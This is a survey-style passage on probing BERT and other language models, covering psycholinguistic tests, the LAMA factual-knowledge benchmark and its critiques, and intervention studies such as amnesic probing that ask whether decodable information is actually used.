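*What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019) moved from grammar to meaning, using sentences that psychologists had designed for people. Researchers have two ways to measure how strongly people expect a word. The cloze probability is the share of people who choose the word to complete a sentence when they have time to think. The N400 is an electrical brain response, about 400 milliseconds after a word appears, that reflects how well the word fits its context. Ettinger chose items where the N400 fails to reflect a difference that people notice when they have time. The published version (2020) explains that the aim is to find out what information a model can use, not whether it processes language as people do.

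The first set tests commonsense inference with 34 contexts. In one, a man can't get a red color off his face after a woman kisses him, and asks her to stop wearing that ___. People expect "lipstick", and the wrong options are "mascara" and "bracelet". BERT-large gave the expected word the highest probability of the three in 79.4 percent of the items. But it was ahead by more than 0.01 in only 58.8 percent, although the expected words have an average cloze probability of 0.74. The expected word was BERT-large's first choice in its whole vocabulary in 35.3 percent of the items. In another context, a man wants to cut lumber for shelves and asks to borrow something from his neighbor. BERT-large's top predictions were "car", "house", "room", "truck" and "apartment", which fit the request to borrow something but not the need to cut lumber.

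The second set tests role reversal with 88 sentences, such as "the restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had served" and the same sentence with "customer" and "waitress" exchanged. BERT-large gave the verb a higher probability in the sensible order 86.4 percent of the time, but the difference exceeded 0.01 only 43.2 percent of the time. BERT-large can evidently use word order, though much less decisively than people, whose cloze probabilities differ by an average of 0.233 between the two orders.

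BERT's clearest failure was on negation. With 18 nouns such as "robin", both sizes of BERT always gave the true completion a higher probability than the false one in affirmative sentences. In negated sentences such as "A robin is not a", they always gave the false completion, "bird", a higher probability than the true one, "tree". The human N400 shows the same preference for "bird".

Ettinger also tested sentences that people are more likely to say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ___", with "easy" and "difficult" as options. BERT-large chose the true completion in all eight negative sentences of this kind, but in none of the eight less natural ones. BERT doesn't always ignore "not", then. Ettinger thinks the natural statements were probably more frequent in the training data. She also suggests that the next word is often hard to predict after a negation, so a model trained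 only to predict words may not be equipped to learn what "not" implies.

The failures on negation contrast with BERT's high scores on agreement. Rogers and colleagues suggest that either BERT's knowledge of syntax is incomplete or BERT doesn't need that knowledge for its tasks, and they consider the second more likely.

Some of BERT's successes may come from associations between single words. When Ettinger shuffled the first sentence of each commonsense item, BERT-large's first-choice accuracy fell from 35.3 to 17.4 percent, but it could still complete some items that contained a distinctive word, such as "checkmate" when the answer was "chess". *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming* (2020) examines such associations separately. In semantic priming, people respond faster to a word after a related word than after an unrelated one. The study takes word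 pairs that have this effect on people and tests how BERT responds when the first word appears in the context as a cue. The pairs cover several kinds of relation, so the study can also show which kinds BERT is sensitive to.

### Minimal pairs after BERT

Minimal pairs are now available for many languages. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) uses BLiMP together with a Chinese set of 16,000 pairs covering nine phenomena and a German set of 82,711 examples covering eight. The Chinese set covers fewer phenomena than BLiMP because Mandarin words change their form less. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review of research on syntactic knowledge in language models, cites studies of BERT in Italian and French.

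Some early failures disappeared within three years. Linzen and colleagues' language models did badly with a single attractor in 2016, while BERT was right 96 percent of the time with four attractors. Accuracy on polarity items rose from near chance for the LSTM in BLiMP to 78.9 percent for GPT-2. BERT's failures on negation and inference come from testing a 2018 model on a few dozen contexts, and do not show that the much larger models that followed have the same limits.

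## Fill-in-the-blank tests of factual knowledge

A sentence with a blank, called a cloze test, can test whether a model has stored a fact, such as where Dante was born, as well as which words it expects. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) collected about 51,000 such questions in a benchmark called LAMA (Language Model Analysis). They wanted to know whether a language model could replace a knowledge base, a database that programs query for facts.

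### The LAMA benchmark

A knowledge base stores a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). For most relations, Petroni and colleagues wrote a template, such as "[subject] was born in [object]", then filled in the subject and hid the object, giving "Dante was born in ___". The model assigns a probability to each word in a fixed vocabulary as the missing object. If "Florence" has the highest probability, the model counts as knowing the fact. The score, precision at one, is the percentage of facts for which the correct word ranks first, averaged over relations.

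The questions come from four sources. Google-RE covers dates of birth, places of birth and places of death. T-REx has 41 relations from the public database Wikidata, with at most 1,000 facts for each. ConceptNet supplies common-sense facts, such as "Ravens can fly". The last source is 305 SQuAD questions, rewritten by hand as statements like "The theory of relativity was developed by ___".

Every answer is a single token, which rules out a birthplace like "New York", and comes from a vocabulary of about 21,000 tokens that all the tested models share. Predicting several tokens would require extra settings, such as how to correct for an answer's length, and these would affect the score.

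Petroni and colleagues tested six models: a convolutional network, Transformer-XL, two versions of ELMo and two of BERT. The table gives results for four of them, including the version of ELMo trained on more text. The "fixed answer" column gives results for always answering with a relation's most common object.

| Source | Facts | Fixed answer | Comparison system | Transformer-XL | ELMo | BERT-base | BERT-large |
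|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 5,527 | 4.4 | 7.6 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 9.8 | 10.5 |
| T-REx | 34,039 | 22.0 | 33.8 | 18.3 | 7.1 | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| ConceptNet | 11,458 | 4.8 | none | 5.7 | 6.2 | 15.6 | 19.2 |
| SQuAD | 305 | none | 37.5 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 14.1 | 17.4 |

For Google-RE and T-REx, the comparison system was an LSTM relation extractor, which finds facts in text. It received sentences known to state the tested facts, but scored only 6.1 on T-REx when it had to match names exactly. It scored 33.8 with an oracle that gave credit for any relation of the right type found in the sentence, even if the subject or object was wrong. BERT-large came close to this score without receiving any sentences. For SQuAD, the comparison system searched Wikipedia for each answer and scored more than twice as high as BERT-large.

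Petroni and colleagues concluded that BERT's factual knowledge is competitive with that of an automatically built knowledge base, but they warned that BERT might rely on words that often occur together. Some of their results support the warning. When BERT-large was wrong, it usually still predicted an answer of the right type, such as Rome instead of Florence for the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti. Its accuracy rose with the number of times the correct answer appeared in the training text, but not with the number of times the subject of the fact did.

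### Searching for better wordings

LAMA can underestimate what a model knows. BERT-large completed "English bulldog is a subclass of ___" with "dogs", which counts as wrong because the stored answer is "dog". A model can also miss a fact because the template expresses the relation in an unusual way. Petroni and colleagues therefore called their scores a lower bound on what the models know.

In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) tried to raise this bound by finding better prompts, their term for the templates. They searched Wikipedia for sentences containing both the subject and the object of a known fact and made prompts from the words linking the two. They also paraphrased prompts by translating them into German and back. They chose among the resulting prompts by measuring each one's accuracy on a separate set of Wikidata facts.

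The best single prompt for each relation raised BERT-base's T-REx score from 31.1 to 34.1 percent, and a weighted combination of prompts raised it to 39.6. Small changes in wording could have large effects. For example, replacing "plays in" with "plays at" in "x plays in y position" added 23.2 points for that relation. At least one of the mined or manual prompts gave the correct answer for 52.6 percent of the facts, but this figure is a poor estimate of BERT's knowledge because dozens of prompts give it dozens of chances to guess correctly.

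Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, dropped the requirement that prompts make sense. Their program starts with several placeholder tokens and replaces them one at a time. For each position, it estimates how much a replacement word with input vector w would increase the log probability of the correct answers, using

w · ∇ log P(correct answer | prompt)

where the gradient is taken with respect to the current token's input vector. It then tests the most promising words and keeps the best. The resulting prompts scored 43.3 percent. One for citizenship contains the words "badminton pieces internationally representing". Shin and colleagues considered prompting safer than a trained probe because it adds few parameters, and they too described the score as a lower bound.

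### Guessing from names

Scores on these tests are a lower bound on a model's factual knowledge only if its correct answers come from stored facts. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) found in *E-BERT* that BERT often guesses answers from names. It correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name.

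"BERT is Not a Knowledge Base (Yet)" measures how much BERT relies on clues in names by removing questions with helpful names from LAMA. The first filter deletes every fact whose subject contains the answer, as in "Apple Watch is produced by Apple". This removed 12 percent of all facts and 81 percent of those about manufacturers. The second filter applies to questions about people's languages, nationalities and places of birth or death. It uses BERT to complete sentences such as "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___", and deletes the fact if the correct answer is among the top three for either part of the person's name.

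On Google-RE and T-REx together, BERT-base's score fell from 29.2 to 22.3 percent after the first filter and to 20.2 after the second. The filters may also have removed facts that BERT had stored, since it could have stored a fact about someone even if the person's name hints at the answer. But the remaining questions were not much harder for BERT when Poerner and colleagues replaced each subject's name with a vector learned from Wikipedia's text and links, which identifies the subject without its spelling. With these vectors, BERT's score fell only from 29.1 to 28.2.

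### Always giving the same answer

Another problem is that a model can score well on some questions by always giving the most common answer. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, report that French is the answer to 60 percent of the questions about native languages, and Antarctica to 72 percent of those about continents. Always answering "Antarctica" would therefore beat BERT-base with the original template, which scores 25.4 percent on continents.

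Suppose a relation has 1,000 questions, and the answer to 600 is French, while each of 40 other languages is the answer to ten. A model that always answers "French" gets 60 percent right. Jiang and colleagues proposed a stricter score, macro-averaged accuracy, that computes accuracy separately for each correct answer and then averages the results. That model gets 100 percent on French and 0 on each of the other 40 languages, for an average of 100/41, or 2.4 percent.

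On the real T-REx questions, the fixed-answer rule falls from 22.0 percent to 2.2 under the stricter score, while BERT-base with the original templates falls only from 31.1 to 22.8. BERT's margin over the rule grows from 9 points to more than 20. BERT must be using information about the subject, although this could be a fact or just a clue in the subject's name.

*Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced WIKI-UNI, a dataset with the same 41 relations as LAMA, but in which every answer within a relation is correct equally often. BERT-large's accuracy fell from 30.4 percent on LAMA to 16.5 percent on WIKI-UNI. Its five most frequent predictions for a relation still made up 52 percent of its predictions on average, even though the five most common correct answers covered less than 8 percent of the questions.

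Balancing the answers may not explain the whole drop. Jiang and colleagues measured 25.7 percent for BERT-large on LAMA under the stricter score, which also gives every answer equal weight. The new facts in WIKI-UNI were probably harder too.

Cao and colleagues then hid the subject as well, as in "___ was born in ___". For more than half the relations, the predictions without a subject correlated above 0.6 with those for complete questions. They found that prompts performed better when their predictions without a subject were closer to LAMA's distribution of answers. For work locations, replacing "x used to work in y" with "x was born in y" raised accuracy from 11.0 to 40.3 percent. The new prompt is about a different fact, so its higher accuracy is not evidence that BERT has stored where people worked.

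BERT's accuracy rose from 30.4 to 36.2 percent when it was given ten solved examples before the question, but mainly because the examples showed what type of answer to give. Among candidates of the right type, the correct answer ranked higher than before in 33 percent of cases and lower in 31 percent. Adding a paragraph from Wikipedia nearly doubled accuracy if the paragraph contained the answer and slightly lowered it otherwise.

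### Training a prompt on a random network

Jiang et al. and Shin et al. used known facts to choose their prompts. These facts did not overlap with the test facts, but they could still reveal which answers are common. Zhong et al. measured how much a prompt can learn from such facts.

They first developed a stronger method, OptiPrompt, which trains the prompt's input vectors directly instead of choosing words. A prompt might consist of the subject, five vectors V₁, …, V₅ and a blank. With BERT frozen, training adjusts only these vectors to minimize the average of

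−log P(object | subject, V₁, …, V₅)

over known facts for one relation. BERT-base's vectors have 768 dimensions, so such a prompt has 5 × 768 = 3,840 trainable numbers. The best version, which started from the words in the original templates, scored 48.6 percent on LAMA.

Training a probe adjusts weights applied to a frozen network's representations, while training a prompt adjusts the network's input vectors. Both fit labeled examples, so a correct prediction may come from those examples instead of the network. To test for this, Zhong and colleagues trained prompts on a BERT with random weights, which has no stored facts. On a slightly reduced test set, OptiPrompt scored 19.9 percent with this network and 50.8 percent with the real BERT-base. Almost all its correct predictions with the random network were the relation's most common answer.

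Subtracting 19.9 from 50.8 doesn't give the percentage of facts stored in BERT. Some of the facts that the random network got right may be stored in the trained one. Prompts may also exploit common answers more easily in a trained network. For example, AutoPrompt got nothing right on the random network, but on the trained BERT it found a prompt for "position held" that always produced "bishop".

Zhong and colleagues also divided the test facts into easy and hard ones. They counted a fact as easy if either of two partly or fully randomized BERTs trained on the known facts could predict it, or if a simple classifier could predict it from the words in the subject's name alone. The classifier learned, for instance, that organizations with "football" in their names belong to FIFA. The table shows BERT-base's accuracies in percent.

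| Prompt | Hard facts (23,493) | Easy facts (10,546) | All facts (34,039) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original templates | 24.3 | 41.5 | 31.1 |
| Jiang and colleagues, single prompt | 25.6 | 47.0 | 34.1 |
| AutoPrompt | 26.7 | 68.2 | 42.2 |
| OptiPrompt | 33.0 | 75.6 | 48.6 |

AutoPrompt improves on the original templates by 26.7 points on easy facts but only 2.4 on hard ones, so most of its gain probably comes from patterns in the training facts. OptiPrompt gains 8.7 points on the hard facts, which is better evidence that the original wording had hidden some of BERT's knowledge. It is not conclusive, because a prompt could learn patterns that the three comparison models missed. *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of factual probing, still lists as an open question whether optimized prompts add knowledge of their own.

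### Paraphrase and negation

A model that has stored a fact should be able to give it when the prompt is reworded. Elazar and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, tested this with ParaRel, a set of 328 prompts for 38 relations. They measured whether a model gives the same answer to differently worded prompts with the same meaning. The test uses only relations with one correct object, and the model chooses from a restricted list of candidates (*The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, 2023). Consistency was generally low, and it was lower in RoBERTa and ALBERT than in BERT, although both do better than BERT on other tasks. Further training with a consistency loss improved both consistency and accuracy.

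A model that always answered "French" would be perfectly consistent across rewordings of a prompt, so consistency alone does not show knowledge. Measuring it alongside accuracy is more useful, because a model that gives the right answer under only one wording may have associated that wording with a common answer.

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, tested how negation and misprimes affect models' answers. Negating a question should change the answer, since "Birds cannot ___" needs a different one from "Birds can ___". A misprime is a misleading word placed before the question, as in "Talk? Birds can ___", and it should not change the answer. The models often gave the same answer with and without the negation, and misprimes easily misled them. The negation result agrees with Ettinger's finding that BERT completes "A robin is not a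 ___" with "bird".

### Stored and stated facts in large models

Modern models can answer in full sentences, so researchers no longer need single-token blanks to test their factual knowledge. But wording still affects their scores. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) paraphrased the wrong options in multiple-choice questions and left the correct ones unchanged. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell by about 12 to 13 percent in models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The paper found that frontier models were also sensitive to phrasing. Without solved examples in the prompt, the small models also failed some multiple-choice questions that they had answered correctly in their own words.

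A model's answers can also leave out facts that it has stored. Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, compared the knowledge that language models encode internally with the knowledge they express, using one definition of knowledge for both. The models consistently encoded more than they expressed, by varying amounts. In an extreme case, the internal measure ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, but the model was very unlikely to produce it even once in repeated attempts. This supports the original worry that cloze scores are too low and suggests that better wording alone may not solve the problem. But a classifier that reads facts from internal vectors needs the same controls as a trained prompt, because it too can learn which answers are common.

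It is fair to call a language model a "knowledge base" only in the loose sense that it stores many facts. Jiang and colleagues point out that a language model, unlike a database, isn't guaranteed to answer a query correctly. A database can also return nothing when a fact is missing, whereas a cloze test always produces a highest-ranked word. For BERT, that word was often based on a name in the prompt or was simply a common answer. Recent models store far more facts, but their answers can still change with the wording of the prompt and leave out facts the models have stored.

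## Experiments on whether decodable information is used

Unlike a cloze test, a probe doesn't measure the model's own output, so a high score shows that a property is decodable but not that the model uses it. Belinkov calls this disconnect between probe and model a main limitation of probing. Early studies mostly assumed that models use what probes find, and several groups tested this assumption between 2017 and 2021.

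### Properties that could not help the task

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained sentence encoders for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, on data in which a chosen property never varied. Such a property can't help a model choose between the answers. For tense, they kept only the MultiNLI pairs in which the main verbs of both sentences are in the past, about 70,000 of 393,000. They built two more sets, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects, and trained comparison encoders on random samples of the same sizes.

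They then probed all the encoders with the tense and number datasets of Conneau and colleagues, where guessing is right 50 percent of the time. One encoder summed word vectors, and the other three were bidirectional LSTMs that differed in how they combined the hidden states. The table gives the probe's accuracy in percent. "Fixed" marks the encoders trained on data in which the probed property was constant.

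| Encoder | Tense, sample | Tense, fixed | Subject number, sample | Subject number, fixed | Object number, sample | Object number, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 82.4 | 82.2 | 76.6 | 75.7 | 75.5 | 74.4 |
| LSTM, average | 82.9 | 82.8 | 79.5 | 78.8 | 76.1 | 75.5 |
| LSTM, maximum | 81.1 | 81.0 | 78.6 | 79.5 | 74.8 | 72.4 |
| LSTM, last state | 80.4 | 78.4 | 81.5 | 78.9 | 72.7 | 72.8 |

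Holding the property constant lowered the score by at most 2.6 points. Much of the information came from the GloVe vectors that the encoders started with. Ravichander and colleagues trained the averaging LSTM on all of MultiNLI, and its tense score was 82.5 percent when it started from GloVe and 61.4 percent when it started from random word vectors. An encoder can therefore keep tense information without learning any from its task. The training loss doesn't penalize an encoder for keeping information it doesn't need.

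Encoders that started from random word vectors still scored 61 to 63 percent on tense when every main verb in their training data was in the past tense, about the same as their comparison encoders. Without the score of an untrained encoder, it is hard to tell whether training added this information or the encoders only passed on the identity of the words. The control also lets other verbs in the sentence vary in tense, which could be useful for the task.

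Ravichander and colleagues avoided this problem with an artificial task. Each example is a pair of strings made of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, and the second string follows from the first if both begin with the same letter. They inserted a *c* after the first letter in a random half of the strings, so its presence gave no clue to the answer. A probe could still detect the *c* from an LSTM's vectors with accuracy well above chance. When they made the LSTM smaller, the probe's accuracy fell but accuracy on the task did not, so spare capacity may be one reason that irrelevant information remains in the vectors.

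These experiments show that information can be decodable without being useful for the task. They don't show that a model trained on ordinary data ignores tense. Testing that requires changing the model's own representations.

### Amnesic probing

Giulianelli and colleagues had pushed an LSTM's hidden state toward the correct grammatical number. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, instead removed a property from BERT's vectors and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. Their removal procedure, iterative nullspace projection, starts by training a linear probe for the property. If the probe reads the property along a single direction w of length 1, the procedure replaces every vector h with

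h′ = h − (w·h)w

For example, if w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), then w·h = 2 and h′ = (0.8, −0.6). The product w·h′ is 0 for this word and every other, so this probe can no longer distinguish the words. A probe for twelve parts of speech has twelve such directions, and the procedure removes them together.

The property may still be decodable along other directions, so Elazar and colleagues trained a new probe on the altered vectors, removed its directions too, and repeated this until a new probe scored within one point of the majority baseline. They then passed the altered vectors to the part of BERT that predicts words.

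Removing any direction can lower BERT's accuracy, so the experiment included a control in which the same number of random directions were removed. A fall in accuracy is evidence that BERT uses the property only if it is larger than the fall in the control. The table gives the accuracy of the original probe, with the majority baseline in parentheses, and BERT's accuracy at predicting words after each kind of removal. Before any removal, BERT correctly predicted 94 percent of words when they were visible in its input and 57 to 58 percent when they were masked.

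| Property | Probe | Visible, random removal | Visible, property removal | Masked, random removal | Masked, property removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relation | 76.0 (11.4) | 12.3 | 7.1 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 (13.2) | 56.5 | 12.3 | 24.7 | 6.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 (31.8) | 89.7 | 61.9 | 54.6 | 33.3 |
| Type of name | 93.5 (86.1) | 92.6 | 83.1 | 56.9 | 48.4 |
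| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 93.8 | 94.2 | 57.5 | 56.9 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 (58.5) | 93.9 | 94.3 | 57.3 | 56.2 |

Parts of speech and names clearly matter to BERT's predictions. Phrase boundaries are the best evidence that a high probe score doesn't show that a model uses the information. The probes beat their baselines by about 25 points, yet removing the boundaries made BERT very slightly better at predicting visible words. With masked words, removing them lowered accuracy by about a point or less beyond the control. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may have finished using this information.

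They also count dependency relations as important, but the evidence is weak. With visible words, the procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random dimensions did almost as much damage. With masked words, it removed all 768, so comparing it with random removal is uninformative.

BERT's errors are further evidence that it uses part-of-speech information. Removing the 12-tag version of this information lowered accuracy on masked determiners such as "the" from 82.3 to 16.6 percent and on conjunctions from 78.0 to 4.3, but on nouns only from 42.9 to 34.3. At 12,700 positions where the masked token was a determiner, a conjunction or punctuation, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times after. General damage to the model would be less likely to cause this specific confusion.

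Elazar and colleagues report almost no rank correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance (p = 0.87). This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because with six properties a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5 percent level. The ranking also uses raw accuracy, which puts names first even though always guessing the majority label for them gets 86.1 percent. Ranking the properties by the probe's margin over the majority baseline instead gives a correlation of 0.77 with the fall in accuracy on visible words. The result for phrase boundaries doesn't depend on either correlation.

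The removal results also differed from the pipeline hypothesis, which places parts of speech in BERT's lower layers. When words were visible, removing the 12-tag part-of-speech information reduced performance most at layer 11, by 41 points. When words were masked, removal had the largest effect around layer 3 and at layer 12. Probing studies usually leave words visible, but BERT was trained to predict masked words, so probing results may describe conditions different from those BERT was trained for.

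### What removal takes along and what it leaves

A direction that predicts part of speech may also carry information about something correlated with it, such as a word's position in the sentence. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues restored the label information by attaching a learned vector for the correct label to each altered vector, then retrained the output layer. With visible words, accuracy recovered fully for the 12-tag part-of-speech labels but only to 73.8 percent for dependency relations, so removing dependency relations had also destroyed other information.

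However, full recovery doesn't prove that a removal was selective. When a word is masked, supplying its correct part of speech gives BERT information that the original model lacked. This raised accuracy to 66.5 percent, compared with 57.0 originally, and a gain that large could offset losses from removing other information.

The problem is harder when the property is part of what the task requires. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) applied the same procedure to models trained on natural language inference. Information about word overlap was hard to remove, and removing it lowered accuracy on the task. Accuracy may have fallen because the models relied on overlap as a shortcut, or because the procedure also removed information they needed to compare the two sentences properly.

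Linear removal can also leave nonlinear traces. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the input words visible, probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below normal. The later layers had evidently recovered much of that information from what was left.

Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Is Probing All You Need?*, measured such traces with a related linear method. They removed the direction that separated words BERT associates with men, such as "captain", from words it associates with women, such as "lipstick". A linear probe's accuracy fell from 99.95 to 48.7 percent, no better than guessing. But words with the same bias still had similar neighbors. The correlation between a word's original bias and the share of biased words among its 100 nearest neighbors fell only from 0.638 to 0.601.

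The fall in accuracy overstates how much the model uses a property if removing it also removes correlated features, but a small fall can understate that use when nonlinear traces remain. The phrase-boundary result therefore shows only that BERT's word prediction doesn't depend on the linearly decodable part of this information in the last layer.

### Tense in a translation encoder and in its output

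A simpler check is to compare what a probe can decode with what the model produces. Vanmassenhove, Du and Way (2017) did this for translation from English in *Investigating 'Aspect' in NMT and SMT*. "He made dinner" becomes *Hizo la comida* in Spanish if he finished and *Hacía la comida* if he was in the middle of it. French makes the same distinction, and because the English verb "made" doesn't show it, a translator has to infer it from the rest of the sentence.

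Vanmassenhove and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 40,000 sentence vectors from a neural translation encoder to predict which of two past tenses the human translation used. For French, it was right 90.95 percent of the time, compared with 64.55 percent for always choosing the more common tense. The system's own translations matched the human tense 79.05 percent of the time. An older system that translates short phrases, with no vector for the whole sentence, matched it 77.90 percent of the time. Vanmassenhove and colleagues concluded that the decoder loses part of the tense information in the encoder's vectors.

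The 12-point gap probably overstates that loss. The regression predicted only tense and was trained on human choices, while the decoder had to produce the whole translation. Some sentences also allow both tenses, so a mismatch isn't always an error. The Spanish gap is larger, at 87.05 against 57.70 percent, but the Spanish system often produced a third past tense that the evaluation didn't cover. For the most ambiguous French verbs, the regression scored 77.10 percent against a baseline of 72.60, so even the probe recovered little information that the decoder could have used.

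### Layers that help fine-tuning

A layer can also be useful when a probe can decode almost nothing from it. In *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models*, Tamkin, Singh and colleagues (2020) kept the pretrained weights in the first k layers of BERT-base, randomized the rest, and fine-tuned the whole network. The tasks were to judge whether a film review is positive or negative, whether a sentence answers a question, and whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. They also trained linear probes for the same tasks on each layer of the original BERT.

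The probes scored near chance on all the tasks for the first six layers, yet keeping those layers gave large gains after fine-tuning, especially with many training examples. With 500 examples, the benefit of each layer followed the probe scores more closely. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that a network fine-tuned on a small dataset depends on the features it already has, while a large dataset lets it build new features from the early layers' output.

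This is a different sense of "used" from the one that amnesic probing tests. A probe measures what a layer's vectors contain, whereas fine-tuning starts from the layer's weights and changes them. When Tamkin and colleagues shuffled the order of BERT's layers before fine-tuning, performance fell on average to little better than a randomly initialized network's. A layer's value therefore depends heavily on how it works with the other layers, which a probe on a single layer can't measure.

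### When ease of extraction predicts use

The strongest evidence in favor of probes comes from Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*. They set out to explain why probes can decode semantic roles from BERT with over 90 percent accuracy, yet a BERT fine-tuned on inference concludes from "the lawyer followed the judge" that "the judge followed the lawyer", because the words are the same. *UNMASK* (2026) again finds that, of the features it tests, word overlap has the largest causal effects on inference classifiers, shifting their predictions by 11 to 15 percentage points.

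Lovering and colleagues proposed that a fine-tuned model relies on whichever feature is easier to extract, unless the training data contains enough evidence against that feature. They fine-tuned models to judge whether sentences are acceptable. In one dataset, every acceptable sentence contained a negation, as in "No student who was wrong ever resigned", so a model could learn the shortcut "negation means acceptable" instead of the rule for "ever". They varied the share of counterexamples from 0 to 50 percent, using sentences such as "The student who was not wrong ever resigned", which has a negation but is unacceptable. For each of 20 pairs of a rule and a shortcut, they recorded the smallest share at which the model learned the rule almost perfectly.

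They measured ease of extraction by description length, which is shorter when a network learns to detect a feature from fewer examples. The easier the rule was to extract relative to the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 (Google's encoder-decoder Transformer) and −0.50 for GPT-2. For some pairs, the rule was easier to extract than the shortcut, and the model learned the rule without any counterexamples.

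Unlike with ordinary probes, Lovering and colleagues let all of the model's weights change while measuring extractability, so they measured how quickly the network can learn a feature, not what its frozen vectors contain. For the rule, the measurement also involved separating counterexamples from acceptable sentences, which the model also learns to do from the counterexamples during fine-tuning. Some of the correlation is therefore expected, since both numbers reflect how fast the same network learns a similar distinction. Lovering and colleagues say that they haven't shown a causal link, and propose testing for one by making a feature easier to extract before fine-tuning.

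Their result is compatible with the negative ones, because a probe can decode a feature from a model that still relies on another, easier one. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) supports this with versions of RoBERTa trained on different amounts of text. The models learned to represent grammatical features early, but needed far more text before they preferred them to surface features when the fine-tuning data supported both equally. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) finds the same bias toward easier features in models trained with rewards instead of labeled examples.

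### From decodable to used

The designs test different things, so a positive result from one can't substitute for a result from another. Extractability can help predict what a model will rely on after further training, but only an intervention tests what a particular model relies on now. The conclusion from an intervention applies only to the directions the researcher removed, at one layer and for one kind of input.

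Removal experiments are more convincing when changing the encoded information also changes the model's output as predicted. If a model uses a direction to represent grammatical number, moving the vector along that direction from singular to plural should make the model choose the plural verb, while a random change of the same size should not.

Recent models can fail such a test even when the probe is accurate, as in the 2026 experiments on carried digits described earlier. Researchers therefore need to test the probe's direction in a model before claiming that the model uses the decoded information.

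## What the surveys concluded and the working rules they left

Three reviews from 2018 to 2021 summarize how researchers interpreted probing results. A survey shows where a field agreed and disagreed, but it adds no experiments and inherits the selection bias and other faults of the studies it covers. If ten studies omit the same baseline, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The reviewers were also assessing their own work. Belinkov wrote one review and co-wrote another, as well as several of the studies they cover, and Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky cite their own 2019 study of BERT's attention throughout the third.

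### The field before BERT

*Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) covered research on LSTMs and translation systems, and described probing as the most common way to link parts of a network to linguistic properties. The studies it covered suggested that networks learn a good deal about many properties, especially frequent ones, and several found more abstract information in higher layers.

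Belinkov and Glass also warned that probing had become standard practice without a theoretical foundation. Researchers usually chose a simple classifier without justifying it, most of the work was on English, and few studies tested whether a probed property affected the network's output. Cífka and Bojar compared translation systems and found that those that translated better tended to have vectors that did worse on classification tasks.

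Some of the survey's evidence is weaker than its summary suggests. Belinkov and Glass cite the tense study by Vanmassenhove and colleagues to show that a network may not use what a probe finds, but they do not mention that the probe had a much easier task than the decoder. Belinkov's later review cites the same study for the same point. Later intervention experiments support the conclusion better.

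### What the Primer found settled and unsettled

In 2020, "A Primer in BERTology" reviewed more than 150 studies of BERT alone. It reported a wide consensus that syntactic information is most prominent in the middle layers. Hewitt and Manning, for example, recovered parse trees best from layers 6 to 9 of BERT-base and 14 to 19 of BERT-large. The consensus is fairly secure because it rests on several methods and datasets. The Primer also concluded that the last layers are the most specific to the training task and change the most in fine-tuning.

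The evidence on parts of speech and short phrases was contradictory. Tenney, Das and Pavlick placed basic syntax in the early layers, and Jawahar and colleagues found phrases there too, but Liu and colleagues got their best results for both in the middle layers. The three groups used different tasks. The choice of method could also change which model looked better, since RoBERTa scored lower than BERT with one way of extracting parse trees and higher with another.

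A model could also score well on a probe and still be fragile. Probes identified types of names well, but replacing the names in a coreference task changed 85 percent of BERT's predictions. Rogers and colleagues concluded that there were still more questions than answers about how BERT works, and that far fewer papers had studied the knowledge BERT uses than the knowledge it has.

At least one of the Primer's summaries is misleading. The Primer cites Ettinger for the claim that shuffling the words of a sentence does not change BERT's predictions, but in Ettinger's commonsense test, shuffling roughly halved BERT-large's accuracy.

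### Belinkov's list of shortcomings

Belinkov's critical review, written in 2021 and published in a journal in 2022, groups the problems of probing under comparisons, choice of classifier, correlation, datasets and choice of properties. He recommends comparing a probe's score with both lower and upper bounds, since a score means little alone. He notes that several studies found the same ranking of encoders with simple and complex probes, but that the ranking can reverse under other measures. For the problem of correlation, he points to interventions such as amnesic probing as the way to find out whether a model uses a property.

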